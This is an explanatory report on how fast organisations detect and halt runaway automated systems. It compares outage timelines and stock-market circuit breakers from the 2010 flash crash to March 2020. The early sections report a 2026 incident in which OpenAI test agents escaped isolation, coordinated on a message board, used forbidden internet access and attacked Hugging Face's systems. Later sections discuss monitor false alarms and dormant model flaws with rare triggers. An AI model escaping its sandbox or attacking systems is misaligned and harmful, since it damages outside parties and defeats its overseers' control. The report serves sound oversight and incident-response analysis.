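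New activity began on 8 July. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents were launched in the tests. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

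METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, which fits OpenAI's statement that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face dates the attack to 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), probably because it includes earlier attempts. Most of the actions Hugging Face recorded failed.

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", largely with its own AI tools. That suggests detection took roughly two to six days, depending on the starting date and which day of the week the company meant.

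It is unclear how much this response helped end the attack. Many of the agents' runs had already terminated early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. By the end of 13 July, little activity remained on the message board. Some of the agents may have stopped because their tests were over.

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about agents acting inside the company's own systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they preserved. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, they realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. By then OpenAI had stopped the active test runs.

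The next stage was slow, even though OpenAI owned the model and could trace its use. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It then found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after the first stop. No customers had access to these models. Finding every copy would presumably take longer in a fleet spread over thousands of firms.

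The evidence on OpenAI's response comes only from OpenAI, because METR's inquiry did not cover it. METR saw more than a thousand of the agents' records but relied heavily on AI tools to read them, so its counts are approximate.

Detection can take even longer. Anthropic, which disclosed its three incidents on 30 July, found the earliest about three months after it happened.

### The times compared

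The table divides the response time for each incident into its four parts. In an outage the harm is the missing service, so completion lasts until the service returns. For the Hugging Face incident, the times are OpenAI's, because only OpenAI could stop every copy.

| Incident | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | almost none after the opening | most of the 45 minutes | no separate figure | no separate figure |
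| CrowdStrike, 2024 | part of the 78 minutes | part of the 78 minutes | part of the 78 minutes | almost 11 days until 99% were online |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 minute | less than a minute |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 8 to 10 days | about a day | 9 days to the last version | attack over before detection |

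For Cloudflare's November failure, detection time runs from the first customer error to the automated test, and decision time runs from that test until the bad lists stopped. Different start and end points would give different times. Cloudflare later said the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which does not match its own timeline.

Even the quickest of these responses is slow compared with the fleet in the earlier example, which performs 750 harmful actions a second. The fleet would perform 1.1 million actions in 25 minutes and about 2 million in Knight's 45 minutes. If each agent can do its harm only once, all 15,000 active copies would have done it within 20 seconds, and the difference between Cloudflare's fastest and slowest responses would hardly matter.

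These incidents are a biased sample. A company that catches a fault within a minute seldom publishes a report, so the typical response may be faster than the table suggests. The table also leaves out faults that nobody noticed or that companies kept quiet about, which could bias it in the other direction. Knight's timeline is public because a regulator investigated, but companies wrote most of the other accounts themselves and had customers to reassure.

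Security firms collect larger samples, though of a different kind of event. IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, found that they took an average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported a median of 11 days from intrusion to detection in the cases it investigated in 2024. The figures differ so much partly because a few very long cases raise an average far more than a median, and partly because the two firms studied different victims.

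The breach figures are a poor guide to the case of the 4,000 agents ordering pump seals, because intruders try to hide and those agents do not. The figures fit better where the harm is hard to notice, as with the SilentCall agent that sent out login credentials in one extra tool call. A fleet with that flaw could keep leaking credentials for weeks.

### Why the decision takes so long

Computers detected both Cloudflare failures in three minutes and sent the fixes to the whole network in six minutes or less. In between, people spent most of the time working out what was happening.

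Diagnosis is slow partly because the first signals fit several explanations. A flood of errors at Cloudflare could mean an attack or a bad file. At Knight, shares piling up in a mixed account could have come from any of several systems. In the Microsoft outage, engineers needed three hours to rule out a surge in traffic. Agents may make diagnosis even harder because they produce so many signals. According to Fortune, Hugging Face said that AI agents increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret.

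A wrong first diagnosis also does harm beyond the time spent on it. Cloudflare's engineers first focused on the storage service because the symptoms appeared there. Knight's staff reasonably guessed that the newly installed code was to blame, and by acting on that guess they spread the fault to seven more servers. Both teams tried to repair the system before they had contained the problem, although Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without any diagnosis.

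Stopping causes certain and immediate disruption, while the damage from carrying on is often unknown. Knight's router handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares, and turning it off would have delayed the orders of customers who had no part in the problem. It is unclear from the published findings whether this influenced anyone that morning. But people hesitate even when stopping would cause little disruption. The run that OpenAI's staff allowed to continue on 27 June was an internal test with no customers, and pausing it would have meant a delay and some lost computing time. They had correctly identified the source of the activity, which may have made it seem less alarming, since a test of hacking skills can be expected to produce strange network traffic.

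Stopping in time also depends on who knows about the problem and who may act on it. OpenAI writes that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who could have ordered a broad stop, were not aware of the board or its significance. Knight had no procedure for a serious incident, so in practice the decision whether to stop fell to technicians who were busy looking for the bug.

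People also miss more when they watch for long periods in which little happens. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer for two hours and had to notice its occasional double jumps. They missed clearly more of the jumps after the first half-hour. False alarms make this worse. Anthropic's 30,000 agents, at the average rate worked out earlier, perform about 32 million actions a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged one action in a million would produce about 32 false alarms a day, or nearly a thousand a month, and a person who had dismissed them all would have little reason to treat the next alarm differently. Knight's 97 e-mails were accurate and early, but they failed in a similar way because they arrived among messages that employees had learned to ignore.

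### What has become faster, and what has not

Detection has improved most. Mandiant's median time to detect a security breach fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 in 2024, although part of the drop comes from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to their victims. For outages, automated tests can now raise an alarm within minutes, as they did at Cloudflare.

Agents can also be monitored more closely than most software, because they write down much of their reasoning. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it uses on its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. The system was not running in the test environment, so OpenAI applied it afterwards to a set of records from the incident. OpenAI already knew those records were bad, and the check did not measure how many false alarms the system would have raised elsewhere.

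Propagation is quick when one company owns all the machines and has built a channel for it. Cloudflare's configuration system reaches 90 per cent of its servers within seconds, but it also carried both faults. After the second outage the company decided to slow the system down, and it had finished the work by May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026). Most configuration changes now go to a small part of the network first, while software checks for problems and automatically reverses the change if it finds any. If a new file is unreadable, the machines keep using the old one. Some services now release changes to customers in order of how much a fault would harm them, starting with those who do not pay.

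This shifts the decision from people to a rule they agreed on beforehand, at least for faults that follow a change. Cloudflare expects that a bad list like November's would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, though a real failure would be a better test. A slower channel is a drawback for stop orders, because staging them in the same way as updates would give faulty agents more time.

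Cloudflare also tried to reduce human delays. It set up backup access to 18 important services, so that engineers can get in when the normal login fails, and held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. These measures should help with the kind of delay that arose in November in the 47 minutes after engineers had found the cause, but they help less with the two hours before that, when nobody knew where to look. OpenAI's new rule addresses that earlier stage by having staff pause by default after an alert, without needing a diagnosis first. On 27 June, the rule would have required staff to justify continuing rather than stopping, though those who considered the traffic a normal part of the test might still have called the alert a false alarm.

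Two delays remain largely unaddressed. One is the time separate organisations take to discover that they have the same problem. In July 2026, this took two companies several days, even though one was the other's customer and they were in contact.

The other comes from dormant flaws. Staged releases work because a bad change usually causes trouble soon after it arrives, while it has reached only a few machines. Knight's broken function had lain dormant for seven years and Microsoft's defect for more than three months. A model whose flaw needed a rare trigger would pass every stage of its release and reach the whole fleet. When the trigger came, the engineers would be in the position of Cloudflare's staff in November, looking for a cause with no recent change to the model to suspect.

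## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and what stopped it?

In the outages described above, people spent most of the response time looking for a cause. On 6 May 2010, an automatic rule in Chicago paused trading in the busiest US stock-index futures contract while nobody knew why its price was collapsing, and the price then began to recover. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September, almost five months later. Researchers have since disputed parts of it.

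E-mini futures are contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They trade only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Market depth is the number of contracts that traders are offering to buy or sell near the current price. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers trade very often and hold what they buy only briefly.

### Thirteen minutes of selling

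According to the SEC, the Dow Jones average was already down 161 points, or about 1.5 per cent, by 2:00 p.m. in New York, amid worries about Greek debt and the British election.

At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it held. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This description comes from the staff report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's key passages at length.

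The 9 per cent setting meant that the more the market traded in one minute, the more the program sold in the next. Suppose the market would trade B contracts a minute without the program. Suppose also that each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in the following minute, because the buyer resells it and the next buyer does the same. The volume per minute then settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09k)

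If k is 5, volume nearly doubles. If k is 10, it rises tenfold, and above about 11 it grows without limit. This is a toy model, and k would have changed from minute to minute. But it shows why volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. A contract that is traded ten times adds ten to the volume, although only the last buyer takes on the risk for long.

Traders passed many contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade, and classed 16 of the 15,422 active accounts as high-frequency traders. Together these 16 rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. They bought about 3,000 in the first ten minutes, and then some of them began to sell aggressively. Other firms spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market by buying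 E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstruct the day from every order, not just completed trades, and find that nearly all of the fall came in the last three and a half minutes. Near the bottom, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, roughly half of all trading in that time, while their combined holdings changed by only 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28 buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number bid for at the start of the day.

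### Five seconds without a trade

The final stage was too fast for anyone to watch. *Flash Crash Conference*, a speech Durkin gave a year later as CME's chief operating officer, gives the timings. The price dropped 12.75 index points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second. The last six points of that drop took five milliseconds, when stop orders for about 400 contracts reached the market. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. For a fraction of a millisecond, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was 6.5 points, compared with a quarter of a point for most of that hour.

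CME had a circuit breaker called stop logic, which pauses trading when executing waiting stop orders would push the price outside a set range. It paused trading for five seconds, from 2:45:28 to 2:45:33, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but the exchange executed none (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). According to FIA, a futures industry association, the pause meant that new buy orders could build up for the exchange to match against the waiting stop orders when trading resumed.

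The E-mini reopened three-quarters of a point higher and gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes. Over the 23 minutes after the pause, it rose 6.4 per cent, to slightly above its price at 2:32.

The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to work out what is going on but a long time for programs that react in milliseconds. Before the pause, anyone who wanted to sell at once had to accept whatever price was on offer, and the few remaining buyers had good reason to withdraw before the next drop. During the pause nobody could sell, so a slower program, or a person who already had an order in mind, could offer to buy without the price moving before the order arrived.

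Kirilenko and colleagues connect this to a theory of market crashes by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang. Standing ready to buy at all times costs money, so dealers keep their holdings small, and sudden heavy selling can exceed what they are willing to buy. Other buyers then come in only after the price has fallen a lot. A pause followed by a coordinated reopening makes traders submit their offers together instead of racing to sell before one another.

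If the pause helped, it did so by interrupting the stop orders and the fastest traders, and by bringing buyers back. It cannot have worked by switching off the large sell program. The pause lasted five seconds, while the program measured volume over a minute, and Durkin said the program sold more contracts during the rally than during the decline.

### Did the pause cause the recovery?

The trading records fit that account. Kirilenko and colleagues class accounts that ended the day having sold far more than they bought as fundamental sellers, and accounts that did the reverse as fundamental buyers. In the 13 minutes before the pause, the sellers sold a net total of about 6,200 contracts a minute and the buyers bought only about 3,700, which left other traders to hold the difference. Between the pause and 3:08, the sellers' pace fell to about 4,900 a minute and the buyers' rose to the same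 figure. Selling stayed heavy, so the main change was that buyers came back.

We cannot tell from these records why buyers came back. A 5 per cent fall with no news to explain it attracts buyers, so some investors might have bought at 2:45:33 even without the pause. We cannot observe what would have happened that day if the exchange had let trading continue.

The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks that the pause caused the recovery. The pause began exactly when the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day, but stop logic acts only in extreme conditions, which often ease by themselves. Conditions would therefore tend to improve just after a pause even if the pause had no effect on traders.

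CME Group, the exchange's owner, testified five days after the crash that the futures stopped falling at the pause, while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, continued its steep decline. Accenture's shares, for example, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40. Many of the orders came from small investors, including stop orders that sold at whatever price was left once ordinary buyers had gone. Exchanges later cancelled many of these trades.

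However, the comparison is a poor test of the pause because the two markets differed in other ways too. E-minis trade in one place, and CME had limits that kept orders from going through at absurd prices. SPY had no pause of its own and still recovered soon after the E-mini, presumably because its price is so closely tied to the futures. CME also had a commercial interest in showing that its safeguard had worked.

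Aldrich and colleagues propose another explanation. At about the time the crash started, trades in SPY began to appear later and later in one of the public data feeds. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required those trades to be labelled as late, and the market began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once they could tell which ones were stale. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so the two explanations are hard to separate, and the pause may have been necessary for the data problem to clear. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary, and the delays might have been a symptom of very rapid trading.

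They also found that the market did not return to normal at 2:45:33. Buying and selling orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange, near New York, usually shifted within seven or eight milliseconds of a price change in Chicago. This response disappeared for about eight minutes after the pause, and for roughly three of those minutes SPY cost the equivalent of five or more index points more than the futures. Price differences had opened up about a minute before the pause, so the pause did not cause them, but it didn't restore the connection between the markets either. FIA likewise reports that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed soon after the pause, while depth remained much lower than before.

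The pause probably broke the chain of stop orders, because that was its direct mechanical effect. It plausibly also caused the recovery over the next 23 minutes, but this is unproven.

### The brakes that did not help

US markets already had a halt that covered all shares and stock-index futures. It would have stopped trading after a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, with further steps at 20 and 30 per cent. On 6 May the main indices were down between 9 and 10 per cent at their lowest, just short of the limit. The rule measured only the size of a fall, not its speed, though a fall of 5 per cent in under four minutes is a different danger from a fall of nearly a tenth over a day. Stop logic, by contrast, responded directly to the shortage of buyers. Regulators later changed the rules.

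The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did slow trading, by briefly suspending automatic trading in any share whose price moved too far too quickly so that dealers on its floor could find buyers. It called the prices that triggered these pauses liquidity replenishment points. The pauses became more frequent from 2:00 p.m., half an hour before the large sell program began.

But the same shares also traded on other exchanges, which carried on as usual. Nomura's *Flash Crash Retrospective* (2011) attributes the unreasonable prices on those venues to this split, and Durkin argued that the slow-down sent orders to places with even fewer buyers. According to The TRADE, a trade magazine, many people in 2010 believed the NYSE had made the selling worse by acting alone. That belief is hard to test because the selling was spreading from the futures market at the same time.

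Exchanges also disconnected from one another. An exchange must normally pass an order on to any other exchange that shows a better price, but it may declare "self-help" and stop doing so if that exchange responds too slowly. Slides that the CFTC and SEC (2010) presented on 24 May list four exchanges that stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an all-electronic exchange in the same group as the NYSE. Nasdaq stopped at 2:37, its sister exchange at 2:39, BATS at 2:49 and the National Stock Exchange at 2:51. Each exchange decided separately, and the last two did so after the futures had begun to recover.

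Trading firms also had their own breakers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that automatic shutdowns took some firms' programs out of the market when prices moved sharply. This was prudent for a single firm, but when many did it together, they removed buyers as the market was running out of them. Stop logic, by contrast, halted buying and selling at the same time, so it did not give sellers an advantage.

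### Who or what caused it?

The staff report traces the crash to the large sell program, in a market that was already nervous. The program produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Over the same minutes, all fundamental sellers together sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, so the two sides would have roughly balanced without the program if everyone else had acted the same. Aldrich and colleagues set out to test the rival explanations and also found this one consistent with their data.

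CME objected that the program was a normal hedge. Durkin said it placed hundreds of small orders over about 20 minutes, using a common type of program meant to limit the effect on prices. His strongest point is that it sold more during the rally, because selling that pushes a price down at 2:44 should do the same at 2:50. The staff would answer that market depth had changed, since an order that does great damage when few buyers are left can do very little once many have returned.

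Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, did not start it but made it worse. On a chart of their holdings, 6 May looks no different from the three days before, and their share of trading was lower, at 29 per cent compared with 34. The harm came from a routine practice. When bids for only about 100 contracts remained at the highest buying price, fast traders would sell to those bidders and immediately offer to buy at the next price down. If the price kept falling, they could buy back a quarter of a point lower, for a profit of $1,250 on 100 contracts.

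On 6 May high-frequency traders made 26 per cent of all sales in which the seller accepted an existing offer to buy, but 39 per cent of those that used up the last 100 contracts before a price drop. They had done this even more on the three calmer days, when the figures were 34 and 55 per cent. The practice moves a price a few milliseconds early when many orders are waiting, but when there are few it speeds up a fall and makes slower dealers more reluctant to buy.

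Outsiders cannot check these findings because the trading records are confidential. The findings are also not independent of the staff report, which based its account of the triggering event partly on an early version of the same paper.

Fragmented share trading explains the one-cent prices better than it explains the crash itself, which began in a contract traded in a single marketplace. James Angel of Georgetown University told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the flow of data had overwhelmed the market's computers. He said exchanges routinely disconnect from each other and traders usually work around the problem. But Aldrich and colleagues found that E-mini message traffic was no heavier than on 9 August 2011, CME's busiest day up to then, when prices were also under stress but did not collapse in the same way. However, they also found delayed SPY trades,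 which gives some support to Angel's view of the share market.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The government accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to fill them, to mislead other traders. Its experts argued that his large sell orders, placed slightly away from the current price, pushed prices down. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

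Aldrich and colleagues think his sell orders contributed very little to the crash. They estimated how prices moved after sell orders of the size and position he typically used, across 34 trading days. The effect over the next five seconds was at most 0.0135 of a basis point (a hundredth of 1 per cent). Repeated every five seconds for an hour, it would come to about 10 basis points, while the E-mini fell about 500 in a few minutes. The effect was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash. Similar imbalances between buy and sell orders had also appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash. The researchers concede that they could not rule out, from the records, that some programs were watching for such imbalances and left the market because of them.

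These explanations are partly compatible. There is good evidence that the sell program was a trigger and that fast traders accelerated the crash, and strong evidence that Sarao was not a main cause. It is less clear how much the data delays mattered.

### Different programs and identical copies

The 2010 crash involved different programs reacting to each other. Waddell & Reed's program responded to volume, the high-frequency traders to the last few orders at each price, and stop orders to the price. Kirilenko and colleagues describe the crash as a cascade among "unrelated trading algorithms". Such a cascade could happen even if no program had a fault that would have caused a crash by itself.

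Copies of one AI model can fail together without reacting to each other, as the purchasing agents did in the pump-seal case. A pause can interrupt a chain of reactions, but after five seconds each of these agents would still have the pump maker's e-mail in its context and would place the same order.

The recovery in 2010 also depended on people and programs that, unlike the sellers, would buy once the price was low enough. A fleet of identical agents has no such group. The service that receives the fleet's orders might reject them, unless it runs on the same model, as the pump maker's service did.

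Agents can interact too. Those that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages, and cutting off their message board might have slowed them, just as the trading pause slowed the stop orders. If copies fail independently, however, a halt has to last until someone has found the cause and removed the trigger or the flaw.

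## Have automatic trading halts worked since 2010?

After the flash crash, US exchanges agreed on automatic pauses that apply to a share wherever it trades. These pauses have since stopped trading tens of thousands of times, but it is harder to tell whether they improved prices. Some halts, in the US and elsewhere, probably did harm, because they took away a price that other traders needed or gave people a reason to sell in a hurry.

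### Price bands for single shares

In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing trading in a share for five minutes after its price had moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause came only after a bad trade had gone through, so a typing error could trigger it. The first pause, in Washington Post Company shares, followed mistaken trades at about twice the going price. An advisory committee to the SEC and CFTC then proposed limits outside which no trade could take place, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The exchanges introduced these limits, called price bands, in April 2013, and the SEC made them permanent in 2019.

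Two data processors, which combine prices from all the exchanges, set the bands around a reference price, the average price of trades over the last five minutes. The bands are 5 per cent above and below the reference price for large companies' shares above $3, and 10 per cent for most other shares above $3. Under the plan that Jarkowski (2023) sent to the SEC in *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, the reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent, and each new reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds.

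The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) uses the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25. Its price bands are $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose that at 11:00:00 heavy selling uses up the nearby bids, and the lowest sell offer drops to $23.75. The share is now in a limit state, in which it can still trade, but not below $23.75. If all the offers at that price are bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the processors calculate new bands and normal trading resumes.

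If some offers are still there at 11:00:15, the exchange that lists the share declares a pause, and every exchange stops trading it. Traders can still enter and cancel orders. At 11:05:15 the listing exchange tries to reopen trading with an auction, which executes as many of the waiting orders as it can at a single price. If that price would fall outside a set range, the exchange can extend the pause. If the auction produces a price of $23, that becomes the new reference price, the bands move to $21.85 and $24.15, and the other exchanges may resume trading once they have received the new bands.

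The bands respond to the speed of a fall, not its total size. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute trades about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average. The reference price may lag behind that average by up to another 1 per cent, so the share is at most about 3.5 per cent below the reference price and stays inside a 5 per cent band. It could keep falling at this rate for an hour without a pause, whereas a share losing 2 per cent a minute would soon hit the band.

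Shares entered 97,195 limit states in 2025, and only 10,763, or 11 per cent, led to a pause. In nearly all the others, traders resolved the limit state within 15 seconds. This short wait avoids many unnecessary pauses, though mostly because computers can respond in that time. Very small orders cannot trigger a limit state by themselves, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. The committee, which represents the exchanges, saw no need to adjust the bands. But these counts measure how often the mechanism acted, not whether prices were more accurate afterwards.

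Even with years of data, it is hard to settle how wide the price bands should be. In 2023 the exchanges asked to narrow the bands for thinly traded funds from 10 to 5 per cent. They looked at trades that the narrower bands would have blocked and found that prices moved back towards their earlier level within five to ten minutes more than 60 per cent of the time. Many of those trades were probably made at bad prices. In the remaining cases, the narrower bands might have blocked a genuine change in value. The regulator rejected the proposal because the exchanges had not shown that it met the legal standard (SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024)).

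### Halts for the whole market

A slow fall that never trips the bands can still trip the market-wide rule, which measures how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. A processor checks the index every second. A fall of 7 per cent halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15. Each of these two halts can occur only once a day and before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

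Regulators took several attempts to find these numbers, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). The first rule, adopted in 1988 after the October 1987 crash, set limits of 250 and 400 points on the Dow Jones average, equal to falls of 12 and 19 per cent at the time. As the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges had raised the first limit to 350 points by 27 October 1997, but a fall of only 4.54 per cent was still enough to reach it.

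That day's halt lasted 30 minutes. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the Dow reached the second limit, a 550-point fall, and the market closed for the day. SEC staff concluded that the halts had not been justified. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that buyers were running out. Many in the industry also thought the limits might have encouraged people to sell after the first halt, because they were so close together and reaching the second closed the market early. The exchanges then moved the limits to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. These proved too wide in 2010, and the exchanges adopted the present limits in 2012.

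### Halts that removed a price others needed

The post-2010 rules had their first serious test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling worldwide. Before the US market opened, SPY was already more than 5 per cent below Friday's close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The E-mini had fallen by its overnight limit of 5 per cent, so its price no longer showed how low traders expected shares to open.

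Price bands then caused 1,278 trading halts in one day, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Most were in exchange-traded funds, whose own shares trade on an exchange. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar cited an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in these funds, about 85 per cent of the total.

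Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If a fund holding $100 of shares trades at $98, a firm can buy the fund, sell the underlying shares and keep the $2. The firm must know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. That morning many shares listed on the NYSE opened late, and price bands had paused others. Firms that could not price or hedge a fund offered much less for it, or nothing. Some funds fell well below the value of their holdings, hit their own lower bands and paused, which removed another price that traders might have used.

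The late openings and the selling would have strained the funds even without the halts. But the halt rule checked each security separately, which made it harder to price securities that depended on one another. Exchanges also reopened trading in different ways. They later adopted a more uniform procedure, which a commentator in Markets Media expected to reduce repeated pauses in the same security.

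A halt may have done similar damage in the currency market. Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. Most of this trading takes place directly between banks and trading firms in the spot market, where currencies change hands at the current price. The spot market has no central exchange and no common halt, but CME's automatic halts paused trading in its sterling futures during the fall.

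Central bankers investigating for the Bank for International Settlements reported in January 2017 that some firms based their spot prices on the futures price. When the futures paused, those firms may have withdrawn from the spot market, leaving fewer buyers for the pound. The investigators also gave weight to several other factors, including the hour, when few people were trading. Still, the case suggests that halting a small but influential part of a market can be worse than halting nothing, because most of the trading continues with less information.

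### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide trading halt rule at the start of 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5 per cent in the early afternoon, and the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the index passed both limits in the first half-hour, which included the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

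*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of those two days, concludes that the Chinese halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. The limits were only two percentage points apart, and a similarly close pair had caused trouble in New York in 1997. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt had reason to expect the market might close within minutes.

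The rule probably accelerated the falls, but it didn't cause all of them. Investors were already worried about a weakening currency and the planned end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shares kept falling after the regulator dropped the rule, and the index lost about a fifth of its value over the month.

### The four US halts of March 2020

The US market-wide rule in its present form first halted trading during the COVID-19 pandemic. It did so four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7 per cent limit. The table gives the lowest point and the close as changes from the previous day's close.

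| Date in 2020 | Time of the halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanism itself worked well. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and all the shares in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But CME did not receive the automatic message, so its staff still had to join a conference call with the other markets and stop futures trading by hand, about a minute after each trigger. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps, and CME let the trades stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts.

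The staff also had some warning. On all four days everyone could see the fall coming, so the NYSE opened the conference call before the index had fallen 7 per cent. People running a fleet of agents would have no such warning of a flaw in it.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted prices jumped around less after trading resumed, and after three of the four halts, more shares hit their upper price bands than their lower ones as prices recovered. This is weak evidence that the halts calmed the market, because three of them came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most unsettled, and some of the calm would probably have come anyway. Another reason for caution is that the group consisted of exchanges, which run the halts, and large trading and investment firms.

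*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares changes around an event with changes in a group or period that the event did not affect. By this method, the March halts increased volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening. They also increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most. On balance, the study favours the halts despite their effects on volatility and prices just after reopening.

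Prices fell further after every halt, but this does not mean the halts failed, because the pandemic was lowering the real value of many companies and a halt should not prevent prices from reflecting that. According to MIT Sloan, Hui Chen, who studies circuit breakers at MIT, asked for the same reason whether the market had needed so many pauses during a genuine economic shock.

The exchanges corrected one weakness afterwards. The E-mini had reached its 5 per cent overnight limit before three of the halts, as it had in 2015, so share traders had no freely moving futures price to guide them at the open. In October 2020 CME widened that limit to 7 per cent. It also began reopening futures five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, so that share traders would have a current price to start from.

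### The magnet effect

A predictable halt may speed up the price fall that triggers it. As the price approaches the limit, people who fear being unable to sell during the halt sell before it starts, which pushes the price to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's regulator mentioned this effect when it suspended its trading-halt rule, though it did not consider the rule the main cause of the falls.

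*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect can arise without panic, in a model where investors behave rationally, given their beliefs, but disagree about what the market is worth. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the market closed yesterday at $100, so trading will halt if it falls to $93. An optimist values the market at $102 and a pessimist at $98, and today's price lies halfway between them. The optimist has borrowed money to buy more. He could not sell during a halt to limit his losses, so he has to reduce his borrowing before one begins. As the price nears the limit, he therefore stops supporting it, and the price comes to depend only on the pessimist's valuation.

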